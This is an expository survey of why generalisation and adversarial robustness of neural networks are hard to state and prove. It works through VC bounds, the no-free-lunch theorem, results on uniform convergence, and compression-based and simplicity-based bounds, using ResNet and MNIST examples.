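# Why the properties of neural networks are hard to formalise at practical scale: architecture, data, optimiser and training dynamics

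## What a formal statement about a neural network has to specify

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. A training program starts the weights at random values, then adjusts them many thousands of times to bring the function's outputs closer to the right answers on a collection of examples. Networks trained this way classify photographs, translate text and write software. They usually generalise, meaning that they do well on inputs that were not among the examples. But many of them fail when someone alters an input too slightly for a person to notice.

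Researchers would like to prove things about how a network behaves on new or altered inputs, but a proof needs an exact statement to start from. A programmer can write down what a sorting program must output for every input, but nobody can write down exactly which images count as "a photograph of a cat". The network's behaviour on these inputs also depends jointly on the data, the architecture (the fixed form of the network) and the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights). Mathematicians can work out this dependence in simplified cases, but it is much less clear that they can do so for networks of the size people use.

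### Layers, loss and the update rule

The simplest deep network is a chain of layers, where the output of each layer is the input of the next. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry of the result, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values, the last layer gives one score per class (cat, dog, lorry), and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. $f(x;\theta)$ denotes the scores on input $x$ when the weights are $\theta$. The architecture fixes the number of layers, their widths, their types and their connections, but not the values of $\theta$.

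Training also needs a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the training examples. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the initial weights $\theta_0$ come from a random-number generator. Computing the exact gradient over a million examples at every step would be slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch.

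The main alternative is Adam. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined it, the method keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. After a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, call them $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The step is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon_0}$$

with a default step size $\alpha$ of 0.001 and a tiny constant $\epsilon_0$ to prevent division by zero. If every gradient were a hundred times larger, SGD would take steps a hundred times longer, while Adam's steps would hardly change. So the two methods take different paths down the same loss, and where many settings of the weights fit the training data they can stop at different ones. The convergence analysis that Kingma and Ba gave covers only convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys. They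 pointed out that it does not apply to the multi-layer networks in their own experiments.

One architecture comes up constantly in this literature, the residual network or ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced. An ordinary group of layers turns its input $x$ into some $F(x)$ and passes that on. A residual block passes on

$$y = x + F(x)$$

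so the layers inside the block only have to learn what to change about $x$. If the best change is none, training can push their weights towards zero.

A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers. This requires no new weights, so Kaiming He and colleagues could directly compare ordinary ("plain") and residual networks of the same depth. They trained 18-layer and 34-layer versions of each on the 1.28 million training photographs of the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error on separate validation photographs from 27.94% to 28.54% in the plain networks, but lowered it from 27.88% to 25.03% in the residual ones. The deeper plain network also did worse on its training photographs, so overfitting does not explain the result. Lack of capacity does not explain it either, because the 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one exactly by copying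 its layers and having the additional layers pass their input through unchanged. SGD did not find a comparable solution. The residual block therefore seems to help less by changing which functions the network can represent than by changing which ones the optimiser reaches.

### Training as a procedure with four inputs

All of this fits into one line:

$$\hat\theta = T(a, S, o, r)$$

Here $a$ is the architecture, $S$ is the training sample, and $o$ is the optimiser with all its settings, including the loss. The random seed $r$ is the number that starts the random-number generator, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the batches. The optimiser alone can have many settings. For the ImageNet networks, they included batches of 256 images, a learning rate that began at 0.1 and fell tenfold whenever progress stalled, a momentum of 0.9 (each step carries over part of the previous one),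 a weight decay of 0.0001 (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and up to 600,000 steps.

A claim such as "ResNets generalise well" is then about $T$ and the task distribution $D$, the unknown probability distribution that produces both the training examples and the new ones. The claim is not true or false until we specify which inputs of $T$ stay fixed and which may vary.

A statement about a network's accuracy can almost ignore the random seed used in training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) defines a training configuration as everything except the seed, so each trained network is a random draw from what the configuration can produce. Jordan trained 60,000 ResNets with one configuration on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test images. But when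 Jordan split the test images into halves, the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other. Almost all of the apparent difference in quality therefore came from which images happened to be in the test set.

Certified robustness varied far more than accuracy across seeds in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026). They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and the accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change up to a given size alters the network's answer, on 100 test images per network. It succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation across seeds of 28.9 percentage points. Networks that did well on the first 50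 images also did well on the other 50 (the correlation was above 96%), so on MNIST the spread comes from differences between the networks rather than the choice of images. The evidence is limited to ten seeds of one small architecture. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per image, so some of the spread may reflect how easy each network is to verify rather than how robust it is. Even so, a claim about the robustness of a training recipe that doesn't specify the seed leaves out something that may matter a great deal.

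Apart from the seed, the inputs are the ones at the centre of a 2020 *Nature Physics* commentary by the physicist Lenka Zdeborová, *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*. She argued that a theory has to treat architecture, algorithm and the structure of the data together, and gave a reason for keeping each. Architectures with many layers have overwhelming empirical support. The algorithm matters because good weights are useless unless an efficient procedure can find them. The data must have some helpful structure, since learning even simple networks is computationally prohibitive on worst-case data. The three also depend on one another, because engineers choose architectures that can represent the structure in the data in a form the algorithm can learn.

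Zdeborová (2019) had already shown the same "inter-play of three ingredients" in lecture slides, with a pointer to a talk E. Mossel gave in Berkeley a few months earlier. The framing has since become common. Louis's slides on why networks generalise, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, reproduce the commentary's first page. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) starts from the same three components, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds capacity to the list.

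Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent version in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They list architecture, data, task (the loss) and learning rule, and count the random initialisation as part of the learning rule. They write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since a researcher can record every weight and every gradient at every step. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because the components interact in non-linear, coupled and high-dimensional ways. This seems right for most of the list, but the data are a partial exception, as they partly concede. A researcher can inspect every training example and still have no description of $D$, which appears in both of the properties that people most want to prove.

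### Generalisation gap and robust error

Let $h$ be the classifier that a trained network computes, so that $h(x)$ is its answer on $x$. Its error on new examples and its error on the $n$ training examples are

$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h(x)\neq y\big], \qquad L_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

and the generalisation gap is $L_D(h) - L_S(h)$. A network with no training errors that gets 6% of new examples wrong has a gap of 6 points. A small gap is not good in itself, since a network that guesses at random is about equally bad on both.

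Adversarial robustness replaces the error at an input by the worst error within distance $\epsilon$ of it:

$$L_D^{\epsilon}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big]\Big]$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines this quantity with the training loss in place of the error count, and proposes training networks to make it small. The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel. The robust error equals the ordinary error at $\epsilon = 0$ and never decreases as $\epsilon$ increases.

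The maximum makes robust error much harder to measure than the ordinary error $L_D(h)$, which anyone can estimate by trying the network on fresh examples. Evaluating the maximum requires searching a whole region of altered images around each example. An attack, a program that searches for a damaging $\delta$, gives only a lower bound on the robust error, and Mądry and colleagues stressed that nobody can be sure a given attack has found the worst case. The chosen distance is also only a stand-in for what people care about, which is whether two images look the same to a person. Mądry and colleagues left better notions of similarity to later work.

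### One input, one network, one recipe

Formal statements about networks differ in how much they cover. The narrowest concern one function at one input $x_0$:

$$\text{for all } x:\quad \|x-x_0\|\le\epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; h(x)=h(x_0)$$

This is local robustness, the property that Le and Cao's verifier tried to prove. A computer can check it because neither $D$ nor the training procedure appears in it. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) says that verification research has concentrated on local robustness because it remains well defined for images and text, where a full specification of correct behaviour is often impractical. The formula compares the network's outputs only with each other, not with the correct answers, so a function that answers "cat" to every input satisfies it everywhere. It also covers only a single point, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*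 (2017) notes that someone has to decide on an acceptable radius for each input separately.

A statement about one trained network $h$ on a distribution $D$ has the form "$L_D(h)\le B$, with 95% confidence". Whoever computes the bound $B$ may use the finished weights, because training is already over.

A statement about a recipe concerns networks that nobody has trained yet:

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n,\; r}\Big[L_D\big(T(a,S,o,r)\big)\le B\Big]\;\ge\;1-p$$

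Here $L_D$ of the weights is the error of the classifier they define. Only statements of this form include the architecture, the optimiser and the distribution together, so claims about how generalisation depends jointly on all three need this form. Robustness statements take the same form, with $L_D^{\epsilon}$ in place of $L_D$.

The bound $B$ can be correct but too loose to be useful. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, which is 90% for ten equally common classes. A bound is tight if, with high probability, it is close to the true error.

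Whether a bound is tight depends heavily on its quantifiers, the "for all" clauses. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, sorted the known bounds in this way, and the classical one shows what is at stake. Let $V$ be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of an architecture, the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way by some choice of weights. Then for every distribution $D$, with probability at least $1-p$ over the sample, every setting of the weights satisfies

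$$\big|L_D(h)-L_S(h)\big| \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{V+\ln(1/p)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is a very strong theorem, since its user need know nothing about the data or the optimiser. It is useless for large networks for the same reason. "Every setting of the weights" includes the choice of a malicious training program that looks for weights that fit the sample perfectly and do as badly as possible on everything else. Suppose $V$ is ten million, $n$ is 50,000 and $C$ is 1. The theorem then limits the gap to about 1,400 percentage points. A cleverer proof would not help much, because up to the constant this is the best possible bound with these quantifiers.

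Narrower quantifiers can make a bound tight, but sometimes only trivially. Gastpar and colleagues give the example of a learning algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same function. Its training error is an excellent estimate of its true error, even though it has learned nothing. A theorem that there exists a setting of the weights that does well doesn't show that training will find it. Such a theorem would have held for the plain 34-layer network as much as for the 18-layer one, yet SGD did worse with the 34-layer network. The useful statements are about a particular optimiser on a particular kind of data, and to prove them the theorist has to assume something about $D$ that is hard to check.

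### Measuring generalisation and explaining it

In practice nobody waits for such a theorem. Engineers set aside $m$ examples, train on the rest and count the errors on the part they held out. If $L_{\text{test}}(h)$ is the error on those examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives with probability at least $1-p$

$$L_D(h)\;\le\; L_{\text{test}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{2m}}$$

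With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. The guarantee requires test examples that come from $D$ and played no part in choosing the network. With such examples, it is rigorous, easy to compute and hard to improve on.

A guarantee computed from held-out error does not explain why the network did well. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) objects that this only accounts for the learner doing well on unseen data by pointing out that it did well on held-out data, when the puzzle was why it did well on held-out data. Gastpar and colleagues call the procedure a post hoc measurement. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives an example using adaptors, which are small sets of trained changes to a language model. An adaptor that takes about a thousand bits to describe receives the same guarantee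 as one that takes a million if their held-out errors are equal. The formula contains only the error and the number of examples, so if the first adaptor generalised because it was simple, the guarantee does not show this.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that, in the classical theory, a simple class of functions is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of generalisation, but a learner can generalise without such a guarantee. Large networks that perform well even though their classical bounds are vacuous therefore do not contradict any theorem.

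Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed further requirements for a theory. Its predicted error should change as the true error does when the difficulty of the data, the number of training examples, the architecture or the optimiser changes. The prediction should also be close to the true error, feasible to compute and proved. A held-out test tracks all of those changes, but only after the network has been trained. They then tested their own bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets. It was non-vacuous and followed the changes in data, sample size and architecture well, but it did not cover differences between optimisers.

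## Theorems on what no general bound can do

Several results show that no single theorem can give a tight bound for every architecture, optimiser and kind of data. Some apply to every possible formula and others to only one method of proof, so the exact assumptions of each result matter.

### No free lunch

The most basic result needs only counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates it with an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Arithmetic on these numbers wraps round at 19, so 18 + 1 = 0. The task is to predict where the function sends 0, given that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11.

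Sixteen inputs remain, and each could go to any of 19 values, so $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. For each of the 19 values, exactly $19^{15}$ of these functions send 0 to that value, so the three observations don't narrow down the output for 0. The same counting argument applies to any finite set of inputs, including all digital images of a given size. A learner that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others, which is the no-free-lunch theorem.

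Most people would still guess $f_1(x) = x$. But another function fits equally well:

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

The product is zero at all three observed inputs, and $f_2$ sends 0 to 9. A small class of functions leaves less room for overfitting, but class size alone does not favour $f_1$ over $f_2$. $f_1$ is one of only 361 straight lines $a_1x + a_0$ in this arithmetic, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that $f_2$ belongs to the class $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, which also has 361 members and does not contain $f_1$.

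Classical learning theory treats the two small classes identically. Given enough examples, a learner restricted to either class will have similar errors on training inputs and new inputs. If the true function is in the other class, though, both errors will usually be high. So a small class limits the generalisation gap but not the error itself, and the theory gives no basis for choosing which small class to use.

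We can't use past experience to choose the preferences either, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a toy model of evolution, where each creature computes one fixed function and dies on the first day it gives a wrong answer. If the initial population contains every function equally often, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. They can do better only if some functions were more common than others in the initial population.

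The count rules out any guarantee of low error that assumes nothing about the task distribution. A guarantee about the generalisation gap can still hold for every distribution, as the VC bound does. Learning from photographs can also still work, because the count gives equal weight to every function, almost all of which look like random noise, and nobody thinks the labels of photographs arise that way.

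### The VC dimension of a ResNet-50

The VC bound limits the gap between training and test error to roughly $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ is the VC dimension and $n$ the number of training examples. ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, has about 25.6 million weights, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. If $V$ were equal to the number of weights, $V/n$ would be about 20 and the bound would limit the gap to about 450 percentage points.

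The true figure is probably much worse, because depth also counts. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks whose non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero or has some similar piecewise linear form. They proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers satisfies

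$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\;\le\;V\;\le\;C\,WL\log W$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. With the constants set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, even the lower end is about 24 billion for a network of ResNet-50's size. The limit on the gap is then about 14,000 percentage points, and bringing it down to five points would take about ten trillion images.

This is only a rough estimate of scale, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes while the VC dimension is defined for two, ResNet-50 reuses the same weights at many positions in the image, and the lower end of the formula describes the worst network of a given size. But the conclusion doesn't depend on these details. To guarantee a gap of at most five points from 1.28 million images, $V$ would have to be about 3,200, or one eight-thousandth of the number of weights.

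The proof of the lower bound also shows why counting weights fails. Bartlett and colleagues construct a network that stores the labels of many inputs as the binary digits of a single weight, which later layers read out one block at a time. The VC bound has to allow for such weights, although there is no reason to think SGD ever finds anything like them on photographs. Counting weights measures what a network could memorise, so the result is the same whether the training labels are real or, as in a well-known experiment, random.

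### Turning a bound against itself

The obvious next step is to look at the trained network instead of the whole architecture. Perhaps the network has small weights, or separates the classes by a wide margin, and a formula could reward it for that. Bounds of this type have the form

$$L_D(h)\;<\;L_S(h)+C(h,S)$$

where $h$ is the classifier that came out of training and $C$ is some measure of its complexity. Gastpar and colleagues call such a bound uniformly tight if, with high probability, the two sides are close for every pair of a learning algorithm and a distribution. "Algorithm" here means everything that turns a sample into a classifier, so it includes the architecture, the optimiser and all its settings.

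They proved that no such bound is uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting. They define that setting without reference to weights, as one where there is a collection of possible tasks, each solved perfectly by some function in the class, that no single algorithm can learn in full from $n$ examples. More exactly, any algorithm's error on a randomly chosen task is at least $\alpha$ with probability greater than $\beta$.

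The core of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose someone proposes a measure $C$, and for simplicity suppose that the bound always holds. Define an algorithm $A_C$ that looks at all the functions with no training errors and outputs the one with the smallest $C$. The function $h^*$ that solves the task makes no training errors, so it is one of the candidates, and therefore

$$L_D(A_C(S))\;<\;C(A_C(S),S)\;\le\;C(h^*,S)$$

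The left-hand inequality is the proposed bound, and the right-hand one holds because $A_C$ picks the hypothesis with the smallest value. But $A_C$ can't learn every task, so on some task its error is above $\alpha$ with substantial probability, and $C(h^*,S)$ must then be above $\alpha$ too. An algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs $h^*$ makes no errors on this task, yet the bound on its error is above $\alpha$. So the bound is loose for this algorithm on this task.

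A single bad pair might be an exception, so Gastpar and colleagues also measured how common the failure is. They call a class of functions estimable to accuracy $\varepsilon$ if some formula $\mathcal{E}(h,S)$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true error of $h$ with high probability, for every algorithm and every distribution that some function in the class fits perfectly. For such distributions, a uniformly tight bound exists exactly when the class is estimable.

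Suppose the class has a large VC dimension $V$ and the sample has at most $V/2$ examples. By definition there are $V$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Let all $2^V$ labellings be equally likely to be the true one, and draw examples uniformly from the $V$ inputs. The sample then reveals at most half of the labels. Compare two learners:

- One happens to output the true labelling, and its error is zero.
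- The other picks at random among the labellings that fit the sample. It gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, which is at least a quarter of all inputs.

In both cases $h$ looks like a random labelling that fits $S$, so a formula that depends only on $h$ and $S$ can't distinguish them. The true errors differ by at least about 1/4, so the estimate must be off by at least 1/8 in one of the cases, up to a term that vanishes as $V$ grows. Any estimator therefore fails about half the time on the lucky learners, or else on about half of all distribution-algorithm pairs in which the algorithm fits its sample. Gastpar and colleagues summarise this as failure on at least 49% of the pairs.

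They stress that the theorem applies even to ordinary inputs, such as a sample of half the images in a collection of natural images, if we assume nothing about how images relate to labels. The result depends heavily on this condition, which allows the labels to be independent coin flips. The theorem shows that a proof of tightness has to use some fact about the labels or the algorithm. It does not show that any particular bound is loose for a ResNet on ImageNet, because the labels of photographs are nothing like coin flips. They think this affects many published bounds, including ones based on the sizes of the weights and on how flat the loss is around the solution, but they acknowledge that other researchers could reasonably disagree.

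### What knowing the algorithm adds

Some of these failures disappear if the estimator can depend on which algorithm produced $h$. The algorithm that always outputs $h^*$, for example, is easy to assess for anyone who knows that it ignores its data. So Gastpar and colleagues next gave the estimator a complete description of the algorithm, but still required it to work for every distribution. They found a trade-off, which is easiest to see with parity functions.

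A parity function takes some of its input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are ones. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity has an error of 0 or 1/2. If there are fewer examples than input bits, more than one parity fits the sample, so a learner needs some preference among them.

Suppose a learner outputs a member of a certain family of parities whenever one fits the sample. It does well when the true function is in the family. If the true function is a parity outside the family but a member still fits the sample, the learner outputs that member and is wrong on half of all inputs. The sample and the learner's output can be the same in both cases. An estimate of 1/4 for the learner's error is then off by 1/4 either way, while an estimate of 0 or 1/2 is off by 1/2 when it is wrong. Gastpar and colleagues proved that,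 for every learner of this kind, any estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.14 on some parity. For deterministic learners with at least six examples, the probability is at least 0.32.

The error is harder to estimate when there are more classes. If the inputs are lists of numbers from 0 to 10 and arithmetic wraps round at 11 (a "field of size 11"), two different linear functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so the learner's error is either 0 or about 0.91. No estimator can guarantee to come within 0.45 of the true error with probability above 0.6, and choosing between the two values by coin toss already succeeds with probability 0.5.

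The general theorem has the same structure. If an algorithm learns one set of tasks well, and other tasks produce similar-looking samples, then nobody can reliably tell from a sample which kind of task produced it. The better the algorithm does on the first set, the less accurately anyone can estimate its error across all the tasks.

Parities are not entirely remote from practice, since ordinary networks can represent them and SGD provably learns some of them with specially designed architectures. A more serious objection is that no engineer needs a bound that works for every parity, but anyone who makes it already accepts the main point, that the bound must leave some distributions out.

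Gastpar and colleagues arrange all this in three columns, according to what a bound takes into account:

| | Neither algorithm nor distribution | Algorithm only | Algorithm and distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be tight when overparameterised? | Not uniformly | Only for algorithms that learn poorly on suitable families of tasks | Yes, it can be |
| Evidence | Estimates off by at least 1/8 on at least 49% of pairs | Off by 1/4 for parities and 0.45 for a field of size 11 | Neither theorem applies |

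Bounds in the right-hand column depend jointly on data, architecture and optimiser, because the algorithm includes both the architecture and the optimiser. The theorems leave open whether useful bounds of this kind exist for neural networks.

### Where uniform convergence fails

Four years earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, had challenged uniform convergence, the main method of proving generalisation bounds. Like the VC bound, it limits the gap for all functions in a class at once. After it became clear that whole architectures are too large a class, theorists tried smaller ones, such as the networks whose weights stay close to their initial values. Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest such class, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm outputs on typical samples, and found cases where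 uniform convergence still fails.

Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and $N$ noise coordinates, where $N$ is much larger than the number of training examples $n$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. The noise part $z$ is Gaussian with variance $32/N$ in each coordinate, so its squared length is close to 32.

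The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which adds $y$ times the input to the weights. After $n$ examples they are

$$w_{\text{signal}} = 2nu, \qquad w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i z_i$$

Since $2nu\cdot 2yu = 4yn\|u\|^2 = 4y$, the output on an input $(2yu, z)$ is

$$4y+\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(z_i\cdot z)$$

and the classifier answers with its sign. There are three cases:

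- **New input.** The noise $z$ is independent of every $z_i$, so the sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/N}$. With 10,000 noise coordinates per training example this is 0.32, far too small to change the sign of $4y$. The classifier is almost always right.
- **Training input.** The sum now contains $y_j(z_j\cdot z_j)$, which is about $32y_j$. The output is about $36y_j$, and the classifier is right with a lot to spare.
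- **Training input with its noise flipped.** Replacing $z_j$ with $-z_j$ turns the output into about $4y_j-32y_j=-28y_j$. The classifier is wrong.

So the classifier generalises almost perfectly, yet it misclassifies every example in the flipped dataset $S'$. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero, $S'$ has exactly the same distribution as $S$, so we can't dismiss it as an unlikely sample.

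A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small fraction $p$ of samples, but these exceptions must be the same for every classifier in the class. If $p$ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all samples $S$, neither $S$ nor $S'$ is an exception. For these samples, the bound must hold for the classifier trained on $S$ and evaluated on $S'$. That classifier's true error is close to 0 and its error on $S'$ is 1, so the bound must be nearly 1, even though every classifier in the class has a tiny true error.

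All of this is consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem concerns whole learning problems, not one algorithm on one distribution.

### Spheres and handwritten digits

To see whether real networks behave like this linear classifier, Nagarajan and Kolter tested a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on an artificial task in 1,000 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.1. They trained the network with SGD on $n$ examples, with $n$ ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000, and the test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

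To construct the bad dataset, Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and switched its label. This dataset again has the same distribution as a fresh sample, but the network got all of it wrong, even with 60,000 points. Pictures show that this happens because the decision boundary bulges far enough near each training point to put both spheres on the same side, while around random new points it tends to run between them. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, which is why they generalise, but that has small fluctuations around the training data, which prevent uniform convergence from explaining this generalisation.

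They also tested existing bounds on the MNIST digits. They trained five-layer networks, one image at a time, until the correct class scored at least 10 more than any other on 99% of the training images. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. The 2017 bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as many images cut the error by about 63% and multiply the bounds by almost five. The bounds depend on the norms of the weight matrices and the distance that the weights move during training. Both grow with $n$, by enough to outweigh the division by $\sqrt{n}$ in the bounds.

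A bound that rises as the error falls seems worse than one that is merely too large. A better proof might shrink the large bound, but the rising one tracks something other than the error. The result does depend on the training set-up, since the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

The negative theorem also doesn't cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as outside the main puzzle, but it is a real gap because the ImageNet ResNets used weight decay. Another limit is that the theorem concerns bounds on the difference, in both directions, between a classifier's error on a sample and its true error. The example relies on a sample on which the classifier does much worse than its true error, while people usually worry about samples on which it does better. A bound that covered only the second case could in principle avoid the theorem.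 Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques bound both directions, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds (which concern a probability distribution over classifiers and usually look one-sided) are nearly vacuous in their examples.

### Splitting off the part that generalises simply

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the method fails when applied directly to the learned classifier. They propose to apply it to a stand-in. Let $Q$ be another classifier (possibly a randomised one) that is similar to $h$ but depends less on the details of the sample. Then

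$$\mathbb{E}[L_D(h)-L_S(h)]=\mathbb{E}[L_D(h)-L_D(Q)]+\mathbb{E}[L_D(Q)-L_S(Q)]+\mathbb{E}[L_S(Q)-L_S(h)]$$

which is true for any $Q$, because the added terms cancel. Uniform convergence only has to handle the middle term, and other arguments can deal with the rest.

They demonstrate this on a simplified version of Nagarajan and Kolter's problem. The inputs are strings of, say, 1,000 bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are ones. The opposite of a string is the string with every bit flipped. The learned classifier is constructed to be wrong only on the opposites of its training inputs, unless the opposite is also a training input. Its true error is negligible, since a random string is almost never one of these opposites. But it almost always misclassifies every string in the dataset made of the opposites, so uniform convergence fails.

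Negrea and colleagues build the stand-in by forgetting the first $k$ bits of each training input and redrawing them at random. This leaves the average true error unchanged and hardly affects the training error. On the dataset of opposites, however, it cuts the error from about 1 to about $2^{-k}$, because the redrawn bits rarely match the exact opposite. With 50,000 examples, forgetting 30 of the 1,000 bits is enough for their formula to limit the expected gap to about a quarter of a percentage point.

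So uniform convergence can still be useful if someone finds a suitable $Q$, but finding one is hard. In their other example, linear regression with more coefficients than data points, $Q$ is the solution that noise-free labels would give, which can be computed only for synthetic data. Neither example is a trained neural network. The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that uniform convergence may work for the simple, large-scale part of a network, and that bounds for compressed networks may succeed because compression removes the fluctuations.

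### Preferring simple functions

Wilson (2025) gives a more sweeping reply in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that generalisation in large networks needs no new theory because theorists have had the right tools for decades. In Wilson's view, they mistakenly focused on the size of the function class instead of which functions the learner is biased towards.

Wilson's running example is a polynomial of very high degree, with a penalty that grows steeply with the power of $x$:

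$$\text{loss}=\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1$$

This model uses high powers only when low ones can't fit the data. A 150th-degree version fits simple data sensibly, and can also fit pure noise exactly if the loss puts enough weight on fitting the data. On three regression problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with the penalty matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every sample size. The number of coefficients is therefore a poor guide to whether such a model will overfit. Wilson calls this kind of preference, which rules out no solutions, a soft inductive bias.

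The matching theorem assigns each function $h$ in a countable class a prior weight $P(h)$, chosen before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least $1-p$, every function satisfies

$$L_D(h)\;\le\;L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{p}}{2n}}$$

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each function $h$ separately, with an allowed failure probability of $p\,P(h)$. These probabilities add up to at most $p$. The margin is larger for functions with less prior weight, and the total number of functions doesn't appear in the bound.

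One natural choice of $P$ gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions, so that $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly 0.69 times the description length in bits. For ResNet-50 with 32 bits per weight, trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the margin is about 1,500 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would require a description of about 37,000 bits, less than five kilobytes. Whether trained networks compress enough is an empirical question. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a compressible network with millions of weights.

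This is a good answer to the claim that large models can't have meaningful bounds. It doesn't overturn the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues, because the formula uses only $h$, $S$ and a fixed $P$, so the bound must be loose for many pairs of algorithms and distributions. For example, if the true labelling has no short description and some algorithm outputs it anyway, the true error is zero but the bound is vacuous. Wilson points out that a badly chosen prior can make the bound loose but never false. The assumption about the data is now part of the choice of $P$, and the bound is useful to the extent that real tasks have solutions that $P$ favours. Wilson thinks they do, and that neural networks favour the same solutions.

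### Simplicity in which language?

Ebtekar and colleagues question this assumption, writing that "we can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but not both". A restricted class of functions prevents overfitting but may not contain a good one. A soft preference over all functions always leaves a good one available, but it prevents overfitting only if the preference suits the task.

They also object that simplicity depends on the language of description. Any prior becomes a preference for short descriptions if we give the shortest names to the functions it favours, and in a suitable language $f_2$ is simpler than $f_1$. Pointing to the past success of short programs doesn't answer this objection, since the no-free-lunch count applies to past problems too.

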